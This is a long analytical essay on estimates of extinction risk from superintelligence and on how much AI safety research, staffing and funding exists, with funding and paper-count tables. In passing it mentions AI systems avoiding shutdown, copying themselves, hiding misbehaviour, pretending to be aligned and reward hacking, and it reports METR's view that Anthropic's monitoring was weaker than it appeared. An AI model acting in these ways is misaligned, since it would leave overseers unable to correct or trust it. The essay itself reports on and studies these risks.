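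Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by about 20 percentage points.

It is tempting to conclude that people who were wrong about progress must be equally wrong about extinction. But an estimate of the risk from superintelligence has two parts:

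chance of catastrophe = chance that superintelligence arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does, would put the overall risk at 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If recent progress convinced this forecaster that superintelligence was certain to arrive, the estimate would rise only to 1%, a third of what the tournament's AI experts gave. To reach 10%, the forecaster would also have to think superintelligence ten times as dangerous, and an AI solving a mathematics problem is not much evidence of that.

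Progress matters far more to risk estimates over a short period. If the chance of superintelligence within ten years rises from 5% to 50%, the ten-year risk of catastrophe rises tenfold, even if people think superintelligence is no more dangerous than before. An early arrival would also leave less time to work on alignment, making catastrophe more likely if superintelligence is built. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. That fits the view that society adopts powerful AI slowly, and people who hold that view tend to think the danger is manageable.

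The superforecasters' record is a good reason to distrust the dates they predict and some reason to think their estimates of extinction risk are too low, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In May 2023, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that hundreds of leading researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The statement gives no probability or argument, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. This helped to attract signatures, but it makes the statement a poor guide to how likely its signatories thought extinction was.

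*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, and competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

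The warnings became blunter in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

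Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

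Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the superforecasters' median, and it covers ten years rather than nearly eighty. He and his colleagues know things that outside forecasters don't, including how their companies' unreleased models behave. They also seem sincere. Coxon gave up his career in the industry, and employees who tell the public that their employer has no plan are probably not trying to promote it.

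But sincere estimates can still be wrong. Alignment researchers are a self-selected group who talk mostly to one another, so their estimates aren't independent, even when several of them say 10%. Hubinger's reason is more informative than his number. If the head of alignment science at a leading company knows of no plan for aligning a superintelligence, it is hard to dismiss the claim that alignment is unsolved as an outsider's misunderstanding. But he has no more of a track record than anyone else in judging how likely an unsolved problem is to kill everyone.

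### Low for now, and what would change the estimates

Some assessments deal with AI systems that already exist. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

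The three reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more private data. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

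These findings are compatible with Hubinger's estimate, because the risk can be low today and still be above 10% within a decade. If a model is safe only because it can't do much harm, that is no assurance that its successors will be safe, and each improvement may make it less safe.

More progress in mathematics or programming would be evidence mainly about timing. In the 2024 study, the 22 participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

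Evidence about control should count for more. If companies automate most of their AI research and progress speeds up only slightly, the academics who doubted an intelligence explosion will look right, and estimates of a sudden loss of control should fall. Those estimates should rise if progress speeds up several times over, or if more capable models hide their misbehaviour more often despite better training.

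The most reassuring result would be for independent testers to judge that a model clearly capable of catastrophic harm is safe because of its goals and safeguards. But we would need to know that their tests work. Researchers can check this by training models to have a hidden goal and seeing whether other teams, who don't know the goal, can find it. If the teams usually fail, then finding no hidden goal in a real model shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk by much.

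## How much research was done before 2023

For a long time, the only support for the claim that hardly anyone studied superintelligence was personal impressions and a joke about insects. Later counts of money and papers supported the claim better, but they also revealed related work that the people making it had left out.

### Dung flies and dung beetles

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom admitted that researchers always want more research in their own field, but insisted that "in this instance it is really true". He wrote that scholars had done more work on how dung flies live than on existential risks. He gave no counts or search terms, so the comparison was only an impression, and it covered existential risks of every kind.

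A chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper compares the number of papers he found in the Scopus database in August 2012 for four phrases: "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". The chart doesn't give exact numbers, but its scale stops at 1,000 papers, and human extinction is far behind dung beetles. An earlier version had snowboarding in place of Star Trek, and journalists picked up that version. *How are humans going to become extinct?*, an April 2013 news article from the Oxford Martin School, says that academics had published more papers on snowboarding than on human extinction in the previous year. The comparison actually counted all the papers listed in the database, not just one year's.

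Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called the comparison "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that somebody will study any topic that exists and that beetles are a legitimate one. But Bostrom was complaining about proportions, and he could agree that someone should study beetles. The search term is a bigger problem, because a paper on nuclear winter or engineered viruses need not contain the words "human extinction". Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that a great deal of academic work bears on individual existential risks. Papers on controlling machines need not contain the phrase either, so the chart doesn't measure how much research there was on superintelligence.

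### The recount

In February 2019, a blogger who distrusted arguments from search results repeated the comparison in Google Scholar, using publications since 2018.

| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| "Dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 |
| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| "Human extinction", "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |
| The same three phrases, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes, and gamma-ray bursts that might harm people | 1,180 |

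Each wider search brought the number of results for extinction closer to the number for beetles. Dropping the word "global" from "global catastrophic risk" nearly closed the gap, but insurers use "catastrophic risk" for hurricanes and droughts. Adding "mass extinction" produced more than twice as many results as the beetle search, nearly all of them about natural history. The blogger then excluded Google Scholar's citations, which are entries for works found only in other papers' references. This reduced the beetle results to 1,080 but hardly changed the results of the widest search for extinction, which put extinction ahead.

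That lead disappeared when the blogger read a sample of the papers. The dung beetle papers were about dung beetles, but many of the others had nothing to do with existential risk, including physics papers that the search had returned because they mentioned gamma rays. If even one in ten of the 1,180 results was irrelevant, there were again more papers on dung beetles than on existential risk.

The recount supports a modest version of Bostrom's claim, that scholars published more about dung beetles than about human extinction as such. It doesn't measure total effort, because governments surely spend far more on preventing catastrophes than on dung beetles. Dung beetles may also be an unusually popular research subject, and one reader wondered how antelopes or sea urchins would have compared.

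The gap in papers is also partly a matter of tractability, because a paper on human extinction is harder to produce than one on dung beetles. As the blogger pointed out, a student who wants to study dung beetles can take some traps to a national park and start collecting, but one who wants to study human extinction will find few classes, few lists of open questions and few reliable methods.

Other researchers have since built more careful bibliographies. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, had 51 people assess 10,001 publications that might be relevant to existential or global catastrophic risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge runs the resulting bibliography and accepts papers on such risks even if they use neither term. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic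 risk research*, sorted 3,437 documents into ten clusters. That is a respectable literature, but it covers every kind of global catastrophe and includes work from after 2022.

### Two institutes

Budgets are better evidence about superintelligence in particular, because we can ask what each organisation worked on. Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, called superintelligence "surprisingly under-researched" in *The five biggest threats to human existence* (2014). He noted that even the people in the 1950s and 1960s who were sure it would arrive within a generation did not look much into safety. He thought they probably saw it as a remote problem. Of his five threats, superintelligence was the one most likely to "either be massive or just a mirage". That is a good reason to study it, since finding out which would be valuable in both cases.

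In 2015, Karnofsky and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy looked for everyone working on the risks of advanced AI. They found a few small institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, which also paid for work on other existential risks, and MIRI raised $1.24 million in 2014. CSER, the Future of Life Institute and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have budget figures. Very little of the work came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

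AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar, was the first proper count of spending on AI safety. It put spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it by MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). This is less than their combined budgets, probably because Farquhar counted only the share of FHI's work that concerned AI.

In January of the same year, Google bought the AI company DeepMind, reportedly for at least $400 million, which is more than 200 times Farquhar's estimate of spending on AI safety. Google was paying for many years of future work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give an idea of how small the safety field was. Even if Farquhar had missed nine tenths of the spending, the true figure would have been only $17.5 million, a small fraction of what Google paid. The claim that very few people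 were working on the danger up to 2014 is therefore well supported.

### A book, a letter and $10 million

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and by the end of that year Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had said publicly that AI might end the human race. In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, then run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico and circulated an open letter, which it published on January 12.

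The letter had four paragraphs, and its tone was mild. It described the benefits of AI and asked for research on how to get them while avoiding the pitfalls. A twelve-page document that came with it set out four technical problems:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wanted;
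- security against people who try to manipulate the system;
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running.

The document also covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs. It ended with the question of what research might help with a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

More than 150 people signed the letter at first, including Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig of Google. According to Karnofsky and his colleagues, mainstream computer scientists had previously paid the subject limited attention. The letter made the subject respectable, partly because signing it committed people to so little. The physicist Max Tegmark, who circulated it, was looking for common ground, and the signatories included both people who feared superintelligence and people like Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was giving AI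 a bad name.

Open Philanthropy could not tell how many of the signatories thought loss of control was worth researching, but decided that this hardly mattered. If they did think so, their support was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, the experts best placed to examine the question were not doing so. This reasoning is fair up to a point, but it means that Open Philanthropy would have counted almost any signature in favour of more research, and only a considered refusal to sign against it.

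Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, several times what the whole field had spent the year before. Although researchers had little notice, about 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total.

Of the evidence from these years, this comes closest to showing that AI safety research was short of money, rather than just small. Researchers asked for almost ten times the money on offer. That doesn't mean $90 million of good safety work went undone, because applicants had every reason to describe their existing work as safety research, and the call for proposals also covered law, job forecasts and education. The response is still evidence against the idea that no competent person could think of anything to do.

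AI companies started to hire safety researchers at about the same time, but only a few. AI Impacts estimates that at the end of 2016 MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. It puts DeepMind second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time researchers. These were the best-known safety teams in the world, and they had roughly a dozen researchers in total.

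### From $2 million to more than $100 million

Farquhar's figures continue to 2017, and other people made estimates for later years. They did not all count the same things.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Groups working explicitly on the risk from superintelligence |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | The same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | The same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | The same (a forecast) |
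| 2019 | $40 million | Spending on AI safety by the effective altruism movement |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Toby Ord's estimate of spending to reduce the risk from AI |
| 2022 | About $115 million | Grants from the four main funders |

For the first four rows, Farquhar chose projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field pointed out to him. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He tried to count money when researchers spent it, not when a donor announced it. Because university paperwork takes months, for example, he counted none of Musk's grant money in 2015 and 37% of it in 2016.

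The figure for companies is the weakest part. Farquhar asked some company researchers and other people in the field how much time went to safety, then multiplied their estimates by roughly $300,000 a year per researcher. Several important researchers had moved from charities and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which could multiply their recorded cost by about ten even if their work stayed the same. Some of the growth in 2016 therefore came from higher salaries. Farquhar also called his 2017 forecast "a very loose guess".

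Spending nearly quadrupled in two years, and the number of organisations with a safety programme rose from about two to more than 50. But $6.6 million shared among 50 organisations averages about $130,000 each, less than half of what Farquhar assumes one company researcher costs. Most of these programmes must have been one person working part of the time. The record for 2015 to 2017 still supports the claim that the field was very small, but no longer the claim that nobody was paying attention.

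Funding for AI safety was much larger by 2022. Open Philanthropy made about $73 million of grants in the field that year, and the FTX Future Fund made up to $32 million before it collapsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, gave about $5 million, some $2 million of which came from Open Philanthropy. Counting that $2 million only once, the total was roughly $115 million. That would pay for nearly 400 researchers at $300,000 each, compared with six in 2014.

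The 2022 figure counts grants in the year funders made them, even though one grant can last for years. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave a centre at Berkeley $11 million for the next five years. The figure may also include money that the Future Fund promised but never paid. It leaves out the companies' own safety teams. An estimate for 2023, based on guesses about staff numbers and salaries at four companies, put their contribution at $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

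This growth makes it hard to keep claiming that almost no one works on the problem, but the field was still small compared with the industry. In early 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, nearly ninety times the previous year's grants for AI safety. Anthropic, then two years old, had raised $1.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic would spend some of that money on safety, but most of it was for building and selling more capable systems.

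The money also came from very few people. Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund made about nine tenths of the 2022 grants, and each depended mainly on one fortune. One of those fortunes disappeared before the end of the year. If the staff of both funders found a line of research unpromising, its researchers had few other places to apply, so the field could have plenty of money overall and still neglect particular ideas.

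### What the narrow counts missed

All of these sums leave out people who did useful work for other reasons. Farquhar excluded research on verification, transparency and control unless it came from groups that were worried about superintelligence, because he could not easily judge its relevance or find its budgets. For universities, one set of rough estimates from 2023 ranges from $220,000 a year, counting only academics who belong to the effective altruism movement, to $64 million, counting other academics' work too.

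In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) defined the field broadly, including ethics, policy, fairness and privacy as well as technical work. They searched Scopus and two other databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found a significant rise in research from 2015.

The rise seems to have come mostly from causes other than Bostrom's book and the open letter, although both appeared just before it. The largest source of growth was interpretability, research on how AI systems reach their answers, and Juric and colleagues think near-term uses in medicine, transport and other areas were driving the growing topics. One of their searches counted any paper that mentioned AI or machine learning together with the word "explainable", which would include a paper on explaining a bank's loan decisions. The journal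 with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Machine learning was becoming much more useful in these years, and people would have wanted to understand it even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

There was much less research on topics closer to the fear of losing control. Interruptibility (whether people can stop a running system) and reward hacking (when a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended) both got little attention. Research on AI policy hardly existed until 2018. The boom in AI safety papers is therefore compatible with continued neglect of the problem Bostrom described.

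The method could also miss things. Juric and colleagues did not read all the papers, and some of the growth may reflect an increase in places to publish. They also point out that much interesting work never reached a journal or conference. Much of it appeared in blog posts and their comments, and MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private for security reasons. Someone who relied on academic databases would therefore have underestimated the work of the people who were most worried.

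In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel tried to list the research that these people had produced. Their *TAI safety bibliographic database* covers work on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They aimed to include every conventional paper or report from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant focus on safety, and found about 360, or 72 a year. They added about 570 other items, such as older papers and blog posts, without trying to be complete.

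Totals are much higher under a broad definition of AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* reports that 11,829 English-language articles on the subject between 2019 and 2024 had at least one author at an American organisation, 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, or more than 9,000 a year. The inclusion of later years explains part of the difference from narrower counts, but most of it must come from the definition. A count of papers accepted at large machine-learning conferences falls in between, with safety making up about 1% of them in 2022.

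*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations, rather than searching for phrases. It picks out the groups with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (how a system can learn what people want). This method finds work by researchers who never use the word "safety", but someone still has to judge which groups are relevant.

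The hardest cases are papers whose methods might help with superintelligence but whose stated purpose is more ordinary. A reader asked why the *TAI safety bibliographic database* had left out work by Dan Hendrycks and others on robustness, the ability of AI systems to keep working when their inputs are unusual or hostile. One of the compilers added the papers provisionally but expected to drop them at the next review, because this research would probably have happened even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Hendrycks later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so a paper's stated purpose may not reflect what its author cares about.

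A measure of how much useful research existed should include work that would have happened anyway, because a method that keeps a powerful system under control works just as well if its inventor was thinking about self-driving cars. Whether the work would have happened anyway matters to a donor who wants to know what extra money would add.

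## How much is done now, in people, papers and money

About 1,100 people were working full-time on AI safety in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2022. Donations grew faster, and the number of safety papers at the main AI conferences grew faster still. But all these figures depend on what counts as safety research, and only a small part of the work deals with systems more capable than people.

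### People

The figure of 1,100 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It consists of about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

He listed the organisations he knew of and judged the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. He calls each final number "an intuitive guess". The totals in his tables differ from those in his text by a few percent, but the people he left out are a much larger source of uncertainty.

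The count is most likely to be too low for company teams. McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. He counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and inferred their size partly from what they publish. One reader thought DeepMind's team had already passed 40. McAleese agreed that his estimates might be too low, because the companies were growing fast and might have many employees who work on safety some of the time.

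A newer estimate is much higher. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. McAleese's technical and governance figures for the same companies total 105.

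The gap is widest at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 25 people and Mentat cites reports of about 200. A few months of hiring can't explain that difference, so the two counts probably cover different jobs. A company's safety staff can include people who write policies or stop customers from misusing its products. Olson's method isn't public, so we can't tell how many of the 373 do research. If all of them did the technical work McAleese counts, his technical total would rise from about 600 to about 890.

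Another reader noticed that McAleese kept raising his figures for past years, apparently because he was finding people he had missed. If he is missing as many now, the reader suggested, the true number is 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese replied that some of the increase came from a change in his method. He also counts only 20 people at the training programme MATS, presumably its staff, although each cohort now has around 100 fellows.

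McAleese's new model overcounts the early years because it assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. It shows 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from the company's founding in 2010, whereas AI Impacts found three or four there at the end of 2016. After a reader who remembered 2015 put that year's total at 30 at most, McAleese accepted that his figure of about 50 was too high. The high early figures also make growth look too slow. The model has technical staff growing by 21% a year, but going from 300 to 600 in three years requires growth of 26% a year.

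Growth in non-technical work is probably overstated. A rise from 100 to 500 people in three years is 71% a year, yet organisations that existed before 2022 employ about half the people in McAleese's non-technical table. Some of them have grown, but the 2022 count must also have missed many people. The table also includes 15 people each from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work mainly on the harms AI does today.

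### Papers

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of these papers (4.2%) as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including those three, and found 2,182 on safety between 2020 and 2025.

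| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The two sets of results agree closely, but they aren't independent. Both come from language models made by DeepSeek, use almost the same categories, and cover many of the same papers. Their agreement shows that the trend holds when seven more conferences are added, but not that the models sorted the papers correctly.

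Silva checked the sorting with a second language model, from Google, which agreed with the first on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research 98% of the time. The models agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether that concern was central to a paper, and much of that agreement could be due to chance. One of the study's authors then labelled 131 cases where the models disagreed, and chose the original label in 96 of them. These checks can't detect mistakes that both models made.

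Some of the growth also comes from a change in what AI researchers study. Silva classifies a paper on tricking an image classifier as "reliability" but a paper on tricking a chatbot as safety. When a researcher moves from images to chatbots, the number of safety papers goes up even if the researcher's concerns haven't changed. This can't account for a rise from 0.5% to 6.4%, but it means the rise overstates how much researchers' priorities have changed.

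Most of the newer papers come from outside the organisations that McAleese counted. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available were. Even if the search missed half of the links, more than two thirds of the 2026 papers would have none. A count of staff at safety organisations therefore leaves out most of the people who now publish on the subject, though many of them may work on it only part-time.

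Counts of conference papers are also incomplete, because they leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety research. The three conferences accepted only nine papers on AI control, which is research on preventing a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. Yet TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving awarded one organisation, Redwood Research, $36.6 million for work on control and on models that only pretend to be aligned.

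Silva's study also gives some evidence that safety research isn't simply displacing research on AI's present harms. The number of AI ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share stayed between 5% and 7% while safety's share grew thirteenfold. Ethics research might still have grown faster without the competition. Silva objects more to what safety research leaves out than to the size of ethics research. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, and none names Black communities.

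### How much of it concerns superintelligence

Six of the topics in these classifications bear most directly on AI systems that people might be unable to control:

- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they can't fully check;
- scheming and deception, where a system hides what it is doing or why;
- agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act;
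- control;
- strategy and forecasting;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

These topics account for 247 papers at the three conferences, or about 11% of safety papers and 0.4% of all papers. About two thirds of the 247 are on scalable oversight. The same topics make up 8% of safety papers at Silva's ten conferences.

This grouping is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on where it puts two large topics, interpretability and alignment training. Interpretability might one day let people detect a hidden goal in a model's internal workings, but it also includes basic research on how small networks store information. Alignment training teaches models to behave as people want. Companies need it to make chatbots useful, and nobody knows whether it would still work on a system much more capable than its trainers.

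| Topics included | Papers, three conferences (2019–2026) | Share of all papers | Papers, ten conferences (2020–2025) | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six topics | 247 | 0.4% | 175 | 0.3% |
| With alignment training | 704 | 1.3% | 573 | 0.8% |
| With interpretability | 904 | 1.6% | 936 | 1.4% |
| With both | 1,361 | 2.4% | 1,334 | 1.9% |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 4.2% | 2,182 | 3.1% |

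Adding both topics makes the total more than five times as large. Someone who thinks today's training methods will carry over to superintelligence can reasonably count more than half of safety research as relevant to it, while someone who expects those methods to fail will count about a tenth. Counting papers can't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about whether the methods will work.

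The smallest group may include papers on scalable oversight that only use one chatbot to grade another's homework answers. Each paper could have only one main topic, so a study of deception that used interpretability might appear under either heading. The totals also cover several years, and most of the papers are recent, so the present rate of work is higher than the averages suggest.

Other definitions of safety are much wider. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as mislabelled examples and corrupted images. Of the eight kinds of risk they identified, the least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes research on whether an agent will let people correct it and what happens if it can rewrite its own code. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report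 2026* (2026) uses an even broader category, "responsible AI", which includes fairness, transparency and privacy.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broad definition of AI safety because, they argue, tying it to existential risk excludes people who approach the field from other directions and leads those who doubt the risk to resist safety measures in general. That is a good argument about who should be welcome in the field. But a broad definition is wrong for deciding whether superintelligence is neglected, since thousands of papers on corrupted images could appear without anyone studying how to correct a system that resists correction.

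### What donors give

Eight funders gave about $554 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly five times what the four main funders gave in 2022. Funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
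| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Smaller funders | $19 million | $10 million |
| Total | $554 million | $1.78 billion |

According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, AI safety grants rose by about $13 million a year on average in earlier years. The expected increase in 2026 is more than ninety times that.

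Many of the entries are guesses based on public statements. Longview's $350 million, for example, is twice the growth in the total on its website during the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate of how much of its much larger budget will go to AI safety, and it includes work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. The funders also give to one another. Lightcone Commons gets money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who are the main donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving.

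Coefficient Giving's $1 billion AI figure is hard to reconcile with its total budget. According to TNW, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, and about half of that will go to global health charities. The remaining $1 billion or so has to cover AI safety and all its other causes. The most likely explanation is that the AI figure counts grants in the year Coefficient Giving commits to them, although grantees will receive the money over several years. If so, the field will receive well under $1.8 billion in 2026.

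Donations per person, using McAleese's headcount, rose from about $290,000 in 2022 to about $500,000 in 2025. These figures aren't salaries, because donations also pay for computing, training and events, and many of the people counted work for companies or governments and don't need donations. But the rise fits the view that funding has grown faster than the number of people who can use it well.

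A good deal of the money goes to things other than research, including advocacy, training and elections. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. That is nearly four times what Schmidt Sciences and the Long-Term Future Fund, two of the smaller research funders, together gave in 2025.

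### A $2.9 billion map

The largest totals for AI safety funding come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and culture writer who is critical of the field. She has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported her finding that a few people linked to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. They included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

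Weiss-Blatt has since raised the total to $2.9 billion, but that figure includes both money donors have already given and money they are expected to give. The total is plausible if both are counted, because donations in 2025 and expected donations in 2026 come to $2.3 billion, and earlier years would supply much of the rest. However, more than three quarters of that $2.3 billion is the uncertain forecast for 2026.

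The $2.9 billion is about five times what the field received in 2025, so it shouldn't be read as an annual budget. It also isn't a research budget, because Weiss-Blatt focuses on groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to development. Her work does support the narrower point that a small number of donors with similar views pay for most of the field, and Coefficient Giving alone supplied 72% of the 2025 total.

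### Governments and companies

Governments have started to pay for AI safety, though on a smaller scale. Britain has done the most. In 2023 it put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute and its partners announced a further £15 million for alignment research. Britain's research agency ARIA also has a £59 million programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years.

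Together these commitments total about $260 million over several years, which is less than Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 alone. The list isn't complete, and institutes have running costs beyond their first grants. McAleese estimates that the British institute has 75 people, the European AI Office 50 and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10. Many of them test models or enforce rules. Berger told the news site Semafor that the British and American institutes had struggled to keep their staff.

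AI companies may do more safety research than governments and charities, but they rarely say how much money or computing power they give it. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised that, over the next four years, this work would get 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

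The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. People familiar with its work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and never come close to giving it the promised share.

OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it had later. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, a fifth of the original amount is 2% of the new total. A useful disclosure would give safety's share of the computing power the company used for research in a particular year and list the projects counted.

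### Compared with capability research

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. That is about 45 times what donors expected to give AI safety that year. The two amounts are poorly matched because Anthropic can spend the money over many years and will use it for salespeople, computers that serve customers, and its own safety researchers.

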